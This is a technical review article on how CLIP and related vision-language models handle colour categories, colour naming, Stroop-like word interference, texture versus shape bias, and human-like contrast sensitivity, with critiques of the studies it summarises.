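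The lower selectivity also can't be due to random colour changes in the training images. Some methods of training image encoders make such changes, which discourage the network from relying on colour, but Radford and colleagues altered CLIP's training images only with a random square crop.

### Where colour categories form

A network can respond to colour without dividing hues into the categories that people use. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, looked for such categories in OpenAI's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 versions of CLIP. For each of six layers, he trained a linear classifier to pick the odd one out of four shapes that differed only in colour. He then gave the classifier sets with no right answer, such as two shapes in the colour being tested, a third in a typical red and a fourth in a typical orange. If it picked the red shape, the test colour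 counted as closer to orange. He repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight colour categories.

Colour categories from the best CLIP layers matched people's on 89% of 209 colour samples, compared with 76% for the best ImageNet classifier. When Akbarinia used CLIP's text encoder to name the colours directly, agreement rose to 95%. Assigning each sample to the nearest typical colour by its red, green and blue values gave 68% agreement. The first layer showed no human-like categories, and agreement peaked before the final layer in every network. The experiment left out white, grey and black because the shapes were on a grey background.

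CLIP's advantage over the classifiers suggests that captions help form colour categories, although the models also differ in their training images. In the conference abstract *Alignment and Refinement*, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) compared 21 networks and concluded that language strengthens faint categories that already exist in networks trained only on images. That fits the 76% agreement that Akbarinia found without captions.

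*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) reports what looks like a different pattern. It compares eleven vision transformers, including two of OpenAI's CLIP models, with a model of colour naming fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can belong partly to several of 86 categories. In CLIP, agreement with the naming model was high at the input and then declined steadily.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Two nearly identical reds have similar pixel values and belong to the same colour categories, so a layer that only preserves pixel colour will agree fairly well with the naming model. Igali and Shamoi removed this effect from their analysis of the final output, but not from their layer-by-layer curves. CLIP's early layers may therefore preserve differences between colours, while its middle layers group colours more as people do.

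The agreement at the output, with physical similarity removed, was about 0.2 for both OpenAI models. It was more than twice as high for masked autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct images, a task that directly rewards preserving colour.

### Naming the colour of a shape

To test whether CLIP can say what colour something is, Arias and colleagues drew 440,000 images of a single coloured shape on a plain background. There were 8 shapes, 11 background colours and 10 other colours for the shape, with 500 versions of each combination. CLIP had to choose a colour word to complete either "The color of the object is" or "The color of the background is". The table shows how often it chose correctly:

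| Background | Shape | Correct for the shape | Correct for the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatic | Chromatic | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| White, grey or black | White, grey or black | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| White, grey or black | Chromatic | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Chromatic | White, grey or black | 0.2% | 99.95% |

When both colours were chromatic or both were achromatic, CLIP usually chose the one the question was about. When only one was chromatic, CLIP nearly always chose that one, regardless of the question. The scores of 92.9% and 99.95% are therefore no evidence that CLIP identified which part of the picture the question was about.

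When both the shape and the background were white, grey or black, CLIP named the right colour more than 70% of the time. The image vector evidently contains this information, but a chromatic colour outweighs it. Captions may be part of the reason, because people are more likely to mention a red car than the grey road under it. Arias and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that CLIP doesn't relate white, grey and black to the concept of colour, which they suggest may be because so many pictures have backgrounds in these colours.

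When the prompt was only a colour word and the picture contained two chromatic colours, CLIP chose the background colour 79% of the time, presumably because the background covered the larger area. In photographs, the main object matters more than the background. Igali and Shamoi trained linear classifiers to read colours from the output of each encoder. For CLIP and the other models trained on captions, the classifiers were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate for the foreground object's colour than for the background's. For masked autoencoders, the difference was 2 points or less.

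### When a word names the wrong colour

In the Stroop test, a psychology experiment, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. They answer more slowly than usual and make more mistakes. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a version of this test in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. CLIP had a very high error rate, and they pointed out that, unlike people, it can't slow down to compensate.

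Arias and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale. On a white background, CLIP named the colour of the letters in 16.7% of cases and the colour the word spelled in 81.1%. They then used 495,000 images in which the word, the letters and the background all had different colours. CLIP named the colour of the letters in only 2.35% of these cases, compared with about 9% expected from guessing at random among 11 colours. It named the colour the word spelled in 59.5% and the colour of the background in 38%.

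Rewording the question didn't solve the problem, as none of the five prompts tested brought the share for the letters above 2.35%. Asking about the background gave almost the same answers as asking about the letters, although a similar change of wording had worked well with plain shapes.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, added an important control. They scrambled the letters of each colour word into a nonsense word, and kept the font, size, position and ink colour the same. CLIP then named the ink correctly about 78% of the time:

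| Test images | CLIP names the colour of the letters |
|---|---|
| Arias and colleagues, coloured background | 2.35% |
| Arias and colleagues, white background | 16.7% |
| Teker and colleagues, 90 conflicting images | About 20% |
| Teker and colleagues, 23,338 varied images | 15.9% |
| Teker and colleagues, scrambled words | About 78% |

CLIP can therefore detect the colour of thin letters, and it makes errors on real words because the word outweighs the colour. The scrambled words contain the same letters, so detectors for strokes or single letters can't be the whole cause. The interference must depend largely on recognising the word.

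Teker and colleagues then looked for this imbalance in the image vectors, using the dissimilarity $1-\cos(e_i,e_j)$ between the vectors of two images. The dissimilarities grew much more from plain colours to coloured words than from grey words to coloured words. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the plain colours filled the whole image while the ink covered only the letters. Going from plain colours to coloured words therefore removed most of the colour as well as adding a word.

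In their other, more direct experiment, they shifted the image vector along directions for particular words or ink colours and checked whether CLIP's answer changed. Shifting it along word directions reliably changed the answer, while colour directions had far less effect.

### Neurons that join a colour to its name

If a single neuron responds both to red things and to the word "red", the network may be unable to tell which of the two is in the picture. The word "red" in blue letters would activate the red neuron through its meaning and a blue neuron through its ink, and CLIP would answer "red" if the first response were stronger. Arias and colleagues looked for such neurons by measuring what share of each neuron's activation on the Stroop images came from each colour:

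$$f_c=\frac{\sum_{j\in c} w_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The lower sum covers the image crops that activate the neuron most, and the upper sum only those with colour label $c$. They calculated the share separately for the word, the letters and the background, and used the results to sort the neurons:

| Type | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Colour | One colour, in the letters or the background |
| Any word | Writing, whatever its colour or meaning |
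| Colour word | One colour name, in letters of any colour |
| Multimodal colour | One colour in the letters, in the background and as a written name |
| Not activated | Nothing in the Stroop images raises it to half its ImageNet maximum |

Early layers had many neurons for achromatic and chromatic colours, and neurons for colour words became more common with depth. Surprisingly, multimodal colour neurons appeared in the shallower layers, although researchers had previously found multimodal neurons only in deep layers.

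The index is weak evidence for this claim. In any one image, red can be only one of three things: the colour the word names, the colour of the letters or the colour of the background. The three shares for red therefore add up to at most 100%. A neuron that ignores colour and meaning would have about 9% in each, and a perfect multimodal neuron could have 33% in each. Arias and colleagues require all three shares to be "high" but don't say how high, so it is hard to tell how much their multimodal neurons differ from neurons that pass by chance.

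The index also can't distinguish reading a word from recognising part of its shape. Of the eleven colour names in the test, only "red" contains a "d". A neuron that responds to red and also to the shape of a "d" would have high shares for the colour and the word, even without any link between the word's meaning and the colour. This is a particular concern in early layers, where a convolutional neuron covers a small area that may contain only one letter or part of one. Testing the neurons with words such as "dog" and "crimson" would help to separate the two explanations.

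Evidence from transformers also suggests that CLIP recognises words late. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong class names on photographs and trained a linear classifier at every layer of several OpenCLIP models to identify the written name from the class token. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end. Similar classifiers for the object in the photograph improved much more gradually. These results make the claim about shallow neurons less likely, but they don't rule out early word recognition in the patch tokens, which Hufe and colleagues didn't test in this way, and a ResNet may differ from a transformer.

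*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes units in CLIP transformers that respond to pictures with only printed text in common. The paper concludes that these units are tuned to the shapes of text, not to its meaning.

The evidence for late multimodal neurons is better. Goh and colleagues' yellow neuron, in the last convolutional layer, responds to the written word "banana" as well as to "yellow". The two words share no letters, so a common letter shape can't explain the response. The neuron must connect the colour with the names of yellow things.

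Goh and colleagues show that colour neurons exist but not how common they are. Their sample of 50 neurons from that layer is too small to estimate how common a rare kind is. If 1% of the neurons were colour neurons, a random sample of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time.

No one has shown that multimodal colour neurons cause the Stroop errors. Arias and colleagues recorded which neurons were active but didn't test whether removing them made the errors less common.

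### Do people and CLIP link the same colours to words?

The yellow neuron reflects an association most people make between a colour and fruits of that colour. *Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás et al., 2025) tested such associations with the board game of the same name, in which players match words to 480 coloured squares. Six people each chose a square for each of 34 words. CLIP compared each word with a plain image of each colour, and the researchers took its five best matches. They used Hotelling's test, a multidimensional version of the t-test, to check whether the average human choice and CLIP's average could be the same.

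CLIP differed from people on nine words, or 26%: "rage", "disgust", "peace", "hair", "mud", "egg", "Barbie", "apple" and "whale". For "apple", people tended to choose reds, while CLIP tended to choose greens. For "egg", people tended to choose the yellow of the yolk, while CLIP chose a whitish blue. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues noticed that CLIP tends towards blues when its choice is uncertain. They also report that CLIP and the human players were both biased towards light colours for "skin".

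The 26% figure depends on a lenient threshold. The researchers counted a difference only if the p-value was below 0.003, to match what a player would accept as a good answer. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 15 of the 34 words (44%) show a difference. With only six people, finding no difference is also weak evidence of agreement, especially for words on which the people disagreed among themselves.

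They conclude that CLIP has more trouble with abstract words. Three of its nine failures were "rage", "disgust" and "peace", but it matched people on "danger", "shame" and "feminism". The list has too few abstract words to tell whether the conclusion is right.

### Colour in models that generate text

Models that answer questions about images usually combine an image encoder with a language model, and they also struggle when a word conflicts with the colour of its ink. Teker and colleagues asked six of them what colour the word in the picture was. On the conflicting images, Kosmos-2 never named the ink, and LLaVA, which did best, named only the ink in 54.4% of cases. Qwen2-VL's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 60% with a short question about the ink colour, but 31.1% with a longer one that told the model to ignore the written word. Across nine other wordings,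 it ranged from 24% to 97%. These models are therefore more flexible than CLIP, which rarely named the ink whatever the prompt.

When no word conflicts with the colour, generative models name typical colours well. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) found that six models agreed with people on 83% to 100% of 111 typical samples. On a full set of 330 samples, many of them less typical, the same models agreed with two computational models of human colour naming on only 64% to 83%. CLIP's 95% in Akbarinia's experiment might also be lower on a full set, because he used only the 209 samples that people had given one of the eight colour names.

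Colour can also change how a model interprets a text. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made images of 100 short sentences that contained both positive and negative words, such as a sentence about a new system that is excellent but has a terrible design. They coloured either the positive or the negative words, using six hues at three strengths, and asked four models whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative. With these answers scored as +1, 0 and −1, the bias of a colour condition is the average score minus the average for the same sentences in black:

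| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 |

A shift of +0.42 could mean that 21 of the 100 sentences changed from negative to positive. For Qwen2-VL, the largest positive shifts came from positive words in green or blue, and the largest negative shift came from negative words in red. These are the most extreme results out of 36 colour conditions, so they overstate the effect of a typical colour. Qwen2-VL's bias also disappeared in longer texts with positive words in one half and negative words in the other, where its answer always matched the sentiment of the second half.

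Ide and colleagues used CLIP to look for the source of the bias. They made images of six words, such as "safe" and "bad", in every hue and measured where CLIP's vectors of these images fell on a line from the text vector for "bad" to the text vector for "good". Several words moved towards "good" when they were green and towards "bad" when they were blue. Hue can therefore shift CLIP's representation of a word along a direction that represents something other than colour.

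This shift doesn't explain the models' answers well. Blue moved CLIP's vectors towards "bad", but positive words in blue made Qwen2-VL's answers more positive. The two LLaVA models, which use CLIP's image encoder, were the least affected by colour.

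## How much does CLIP rely on texture?

The tests with coloured shapes showed that CLIP's image vector can encode a colour that doesn't determine the model's answer. The same may be true of texture, the repeated fine pattern of a surface such as fur, bark or knitted wool. CLIP has texture features in its early and middle layers, but we can't tell from that alone whether it recognises an elephant by its wrinkled skin or by its outline.

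### Can texture be read from CLIP?

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistently CLIP represents textures. The researchers took 5,640 photographs of textures and used three programs to make artificial copies of each. The crudest copies are patterns of black and white squares that reproduce only some relations between neighbouring pixels. The second kind is greyscale and keeps more of the structure. The most realistic copies also keep the colours, and are made by a program that matches correlations between the features of VGG-19, a convolutional classifier.

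If a layer captures the texture itself, photographs that lie close together in it should have copies that also lie close together. For each photograph $i$, the researchers found its nearest neighbour, then looked up how near that neighbour's copy was to the copy of $i$. If $r_i$ is its rank, with 1 for the nearest, the information imbalance is

$$I=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The imbalance is almost 0 if the nearest neighbours always match and about 1 if the ranks are random. In CLIP's best layers, the imbalance between the photographs and the two better kinds of copy was at most about 0.1, or an average rank of about 280 out of 5,640. For the black and white squares, it was about 0.65, or an average rank of about 1,800. DINOv2 and iGPT, two transformers trained without captions, showed the same pattern. In VGG-19, the imbalance was about 0.9 for every kind of copy.

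De Paolis and colleagues also showed 51 people three textures for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick the odd one out. People tended to confuse the kinds of texture that the transformers represented similarly, while VGG-19's results did not correlate significantly with people's. Four kinds of texture give only six pairs to compare, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The paper attributes the difference to architecture, but VGG-19 is its only convolutional network. The paper also says all four models were trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was not, so the training data could explain the difference too. Still, the results are good evidence that CLIP preserves texture in its layers, though they don't show whether CLIP uses it to name objects.

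### The cue-conflict test

One way to test whether a model relies on shape or texture is to show it images in which the two conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until its features in a classifier resemble those of the cat and the correlations between its features resemble those of the elephant skin. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, they made 1,280 images in 16 categories.

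The participants saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024), for example, leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, so 1,200 remain. Its figures imply that CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels named the shape or texture category in 83.75% of these, or 1,005 images. About 602 of those answers matched the shape and 403 the texture, which gives a shape bias of 602/1,005, or 59.9%. The other 195 answers matched neither and aren't counted.

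| Who or what classified the images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 59.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All the networks below CLIP in the table are ImageNet classifiers. One of them, InceptionV1, the architecture in which the Circuits team found families of curve detectors, followed texture in 69% of the answers that counted. So finding detectors for parts of shapes in a network doesn't show that the network classifies images by shape.

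Geirhos and colleagues also repainted the ImageNet training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn to rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape, depending on its training data.

### CLIP compared with other models

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested 51 CLIP models, 32 more fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 models trained without captions. The CLIP models without fine-tuning tended to have the strongest shape bias. This was true even of those with convolutional encoders, so the transformer can't be the whole reason.

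A larger model doesn't always have a higher shape bias. Of two models trained on the same 80 million captioned images, the larger ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of 0.54 and the smaller ViT-B/32 had 0.63. The smaller model also cuts the image into larger patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Tu and colleagues conclude that CLIP is biased towards shape. This is true relative to most classifiers, but one of the models in their extended study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), has a shape bias of 0.473, so it follows texture slightly more often than shape. All these models are also far from the human shape bias.

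Further training on ImageNet, called fine-tuning, moves CLIP back towards texture. The extended study compares several ways of doing it:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| Standard fine-tuning on class labels | 0.401 | 0.345 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.561 | 0.448 |
| CoOp | 0.549 | 0.472 |
| Tip-Adapter | 0.579 | 0.487 |

Standard fine-tuning trains the image encoder together with an ordinary classifier. Contrastive fine-tuning keeps matching images with text, using sentences that contain the class names. It preserved nearly all of the shape bias. Tu and colleagues infer that the ImageNet pictures may not be the main cause of the decline in shape bias, and that matching images with text helps maintain the bias.

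The contrastive result supports them, although the method may simply have changed the encoder less. CoOp and Tip-Adapter are weaker evidence. CoOp learns a better prompt and Tip-Adapter adds a small component to the finished model. Both leave the image encoder as it was, so one would expect little change.

Tu and colleagues also compared seven pairs of fine-tuned models that differed in image resolution. In every pair, the model trained on larger images had a shape bias 6 to 12 percentage points lower and was equally or slightly more accurate on ImageNet. A likely reason is that larger images show fine patterns more clearly, which makes texture a more useful cue. The difference between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 fits this explanation, since smaller patches also give the model a finer view. But ViT-L/14 has even smaller patches and a shape bias of 59.9%, so other factors must matter too.

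### Language models that use CLIP's encoder

Systems that pair CLIP's image encoder with a language model could in principle favour a different cue. Gavrikov and colleagues gave such systems the cue-conflict images with the 16 categories as multiple-choice answers, and tested each system's image encoder separately:

| Language model | Shape bias | Change from its encoder, in points |
|---|---|---|
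| LLaVA v1.5 7B | 61.4% | +1.5 |
| LLaVA v1.5 13B | 64.1% | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 57.2% | −2.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | −3.9 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | +7.4 |
| Emu2-Chat | 52.9% | −9.5 |

The four LLaVA models in the table use OpenAI's CLIP, and the other two use later encoders of the same type. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven systems, each with its own encoder. Five relied more on shape than their encoder did and six relied more on texture, but only four of these differences were statistically significant. This gives little support to their claim that language models tend towards shape more than a plain image encoder would.

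Experiments that altered the images give better evidence that the encoder passes on both shape and texture. Adding noise, which hides fine texture, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias from 59.2% to as much as 89.5%. Cutting the images into small patches and shuffling them lowered it to 8.4%. Both changes reduced overall accuracy, but up to a point the model also got better at naming the cue that remained. It can therefore use either cue when the other is weak.

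When an image has conflicting shape and texture cues, the language model seems to base its answer on only one. In three models with accessible answer probabilities, nearly all the probability went to a single option. The second most probable answer rarely matched the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases.

Prompts can change a model's choice between shape and texture to some extent. The researchers first asked models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture", then had another language model search for more effective wordings. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, which has its own large image encoder instead of OpenAI's, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. A neutral question gave 68.3%, so prompts moved the model much further towards texture than towards shape. The search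 used the same images as the test, so its best prompts might work less well on new ones.

People can also only partly switch from shape to texture. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shape and name the texture, their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

### From texture to shape during training

CLIP develops its shape bias during training. *Evolution of CLIP representations* (2026) reports tests of CLIP models of several sizes after each epoch, or pass through the training data. Early in training, the models depend strongly on texture. They become more sensitive to shape as training continues, but remain more texture-biased than people.

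CLIP models' agreement with human judgements of image quality peaks early in training and then declines, even as the models become better at classifying images. To measure this agreement, researchers ask people how badly a distortion such as blur has damaged a picture, then check whether CLIP's vectors for the original and the distorted copy are further apart when people see more damage. Sensitivity to noise is also highest early in training. A model can therefore move closer to the human preference for shape while its response to small changes in an image becomes less like a person's.

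All three trends may have the same cause. An encoder that responds to every change in fine pattern will depend on texture, react strongly to noise and detect the distortions that people notice. As it becomes less sensitive to fine patterns during training, all three should decline together. Similar training curves can't establish this explanation, because any two quantities that fall steadily over the same period will be correlated.

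Suppose that at six points in training, texture bias measures 10, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 2, and noise sensitivity measures 10, 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3. Their correlation is 0.98, but only because both fall during training. From one point to the next, texture bias falls by 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, while noise sensitivity falls by 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The correlation between these changes is −1, because each measure falls more when the other falls less.

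A better test would change one quantity and see whether the others also change. Standard fine-tuning on ImageNet moves CLIP back towards relying on texture. If texture reliance shares a mechanism with noise sensitivity and agreement with people's image-quality ratings, fine-tuning should increase those as well. Fine-tuning changes other things too, but if this prediction failed, that would count against the explanation.

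Measurements of shape bias from the start of training also call for caution. A model that has barely begun to learn will name few objects correctly by shape or texture, so its shape bias is a ratio of two small numbers.

### Problems with the cue-conflict test

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses of the ratio, including this one. A model that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The shape bias can also rise because a model has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

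The images are often unclear, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both the shape and the texture, participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also agreed much less about textures than about shapes. People in the original experiment may therefore have favored shape partly because they couldn't identify some of the textures.

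*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points to two further problems. The icons that participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Style transfer also covers the background with the texture, giving networks far more texture than shape. Both problems would exaggerate the gap between people and networks. They matter less when we compare models with each other, because all the models see the same images.

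Measured shape bias also depends on the list of possible answers. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional ImageNet classifiers choose any of their classes, the classifiers named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% on average. When Kim and colleagues counted only the test's own categories, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so its shape bias always depends on which names the researcher offers.

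### Testing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues propose a test without conflicts. Their shape images show an object's contours in white on black, and their texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. For each cue, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

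where $r_i$ is the position of the correct class in the model's ranking of all classes. If the correct class comes first, second and fourth in three images, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. The preference for shape is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

An ordinary ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between texture and shape, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. Three OpenCLIP transformers all showed a statistically significant preference for shape, whereas the cue-conflict result was significant for only one of them.

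The preference for shape may partly reflect the choice of images. The shapes and textures come from different categories, and hourglass outlines may be easier to recognise than patches of strawberry. People also did better on the shapes (99%) than on the textures (87%). The researchers added a classifier trained on ImageNet to each frozen encoder, so the test measures what can be read from CLIP's representation, not how CLIP matches images to captions.

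Burgert and colleagues instead start from ordinary photographs and weaken one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffle the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They smooth away texture with a filter that largely preserves edges, and remove colour by turning the image grey. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept:

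| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| Transformer classifier | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |

CLIP came closest to people of the twelve networks tested. It lost only about 5% of its accuracy when texture was weakened, a quarter of what the basic ResNet-50 lost. This figure probably understates CLIP's use of texture, since the filter left about half of the texture by the researchers' measures. They also chose mostly easy images, which a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence. Burgert and colleagues added up the CLIP model's probabilities for ImageNet classes, so it appears to have had an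 ImageNet classifier attached. If it was fine-tuned, Tu and colleagues' results suggest that the original CLIP would depend on texture somewhat less.

The 5% loss is compatible with the cue-conflict result, in which CLIP ViT-L/14 followed texture in 40% of the answers that counted, because the tests measure different things. In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the skin and the outline support the same answer, so a model that uses both loses little when one becomes weaker. When they support different answers, as in a cue-conflict image, even a modest use of texture can change the result.

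CLIP lost far more, about 24%, when the researchers disrupted local shape by shuffling pieces of the image. Shuffling preserves the texture, colours and many small edges inside each piece, but changes how the pieces fit together. The cuts also create false edges, which may account for some of the loss. Even so, predicting CLIP's answer would probably require knowing how the textures, colours and edges in a picture are arranged, as well as which ones are present.

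## Does CLIP register contrast and fine detail as people do?

People could easily see the textures and shapes in those tests, but photographs also contain patterns that people can barely see or miss, such as faint stripes, fine grain and the marks left by JPEG compression. CLIP receives the pixel values without the blurring that happens in the eye, so its output may depend on details that a person never notices.

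### Contrast, frequency, masking and constancy

Contrast is the difference in brightness between the light and dark parts of a pattern, relative to the average. Black print on white paper has high contrast, and the same page seen through fog has low contrast. For stripes, it is

$$c=\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}$$

so stripes that alternate between brightness 90 and 110 have a contrast of 0.1.

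Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, in cycles per degree of the visual field. A cycle is one light and one dark stripe, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. When someone backs away from a poster, the small print becomes unreadable first because more of its strokes fall within each degree. People detect faint stripes best at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the lowest contrast a person can see, so someone who can just see stripes with a contrast of 0.005 has a sensitivity of 200.

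In contrast masking, one pattern makes another harder to see. For example, a coffee stain is easier to miss on a patterned tablecloth than on a white one. The effect is strongest when the two patterns have similar frequencies and orientations.

Contrast constancy applies to patterns well above the threshold of visibility. For example, a striped shirt doesn't seem to fade as its wearer walks away, even though the stripes become finer on the viewer's retina.

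### Nine tests with stripes and noise

*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested image encoders on patterns for which human data already existed. Its list of 45 models includes 14 CLIP models, five with OpenAI's original weights. The list also includes ColorVideoVDP, a program built to imitate human vision, and the raw pixels with no encoder, as reference points.

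Six tests measured detection. The encoder received a plain grey image and one with a faint pattern, either a Gabor patch or random noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies. Two more tests covered masking, and the last covered constancy. If $F_T$ and $F_R$ are the encoder's outputs for the test and reference images, the difference between them is

$$S=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\lVert F_T\rVert\,\lVert F_R\rVert}\right)$$

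This is the angle between the outputs as a share of 180 degrees, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Cai and colleagues tried other measures and kept this one because it best matched the human data. This choice slightly favours the models.

To score an encoder on detection or masking, they took patterns at half to twice the contrast that people need to see them. They then calculated the rank correlation between that multiple and $S$. An invented example, with $S$ in thousandths, shows what the score rewards:

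| | Half the human threshold | At the threshold | Twice the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse stripes, both encoders | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fine stripes, encoder A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fine stripes, encoder B | 11 | 12 | 13 |

Encoder A scores 1. Encoder B scores only 0.48 because it is far too sensitive to the fine stripes, even though its response rises with contrast for both kinds.

### How CLIP scored

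In the table, higher scores are better except in the last row, which gives an error:

| Test | Raw pixels | OpenAI's ViT-B/16 | All 14 CLIP models | 8 DINOv2 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, grey Gabors | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.34–0.59 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Frequency, grey noise | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.23–0.66 | 0.43–0.57 |
| Frequency, red-green Gabors | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.30–0.48 | 0.41–0.53 |
| Frequency, yellow-violet Gabors | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.27–0.73 | 0.43–0.80 |
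| Brightness of the image | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.11–0.57 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Size of the pattern | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.97 | 0.48–0.95 |
| Masking by stripes | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.35–0.88 | 0.72–0.95 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46–0.96 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Constancy (error) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.35–0.72 | 0.26–0.38 |

CLIP's sensitivity to faint patterns doesn't vary with frequency the way people's does. Cai and colleagues describe its response as very inconsistent across frequencies, whereas DINOv2 is most sensitive to middle frequencies, roughly as people are. The patch grid might be part of the reason. At the scale they used, stripes of 3.75 cycles per degree repeat every 16 pixels, so in ViT-B/16 every patch of a full-width grating looks the same, while slightly finer stripes look different from patch to patch. But patches can't be the main cause, because CLIP's eight convolutional models, which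 have no patch grid, scored only 0.23 to 0.36 in the noise test, while its six transformers scored 0.50 to 0.66.

With coloured patterns, people's sensitivity shifts towards coarser stripes, and none of the models followed this shift.

As images became darker, all the encoders lost sensitivity faster than people do, especially CLIP. Cai and colleagues suspect this is because the training images are mostly well exposed and hold little information in dark areas. The test images support this explanation. The darkest had a brightness of 0.1 candelas per square metre on a simulated display with a maximum of 400, which is less than one step above black on the 0–255 scale of standard digital images. An ordinary image file can't store a faint pattern at that level, so the researchers had to give the encoders fractional pixel values. CLIP is therefore unlikely to have seen such a pattern in training.

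The size test says little about the encoders, because a larger pattern changes more pixels and the raw pixels already score 0.90.

Agreement with people was best on masking. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because natural images are full of overlapping patterns but rarely show a faint pattern on a uniform background. Among CLIP models, the high scores come mainly from those trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. The LAION version of ViT-B/32 scored 0.88 and 0.96 on the two masking tests, compared with 0.40 and 0.77 for OpenAI's version. The two share an architecture, so the difference must come from training. OpenAI's models were on the whole no closer to people than the raw pixels were.

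To test contrast constancy, the researchers looked for the contrast at which stripes of a given frequency differed from plain grey as much as reference stripes did. They report that CLIP and DINOv2 roughly follow the human pattern. Raw pixels do too, because the angle between a striped image and a grey one depends on the contrast of the stripes and hardly at all on their width. All 14 CLIP models had larger errors than the raw pixels, so CLIP's encoder loses some of the constancy already present in its input. Only one DINOv2 model had smaller errors than the pixels.

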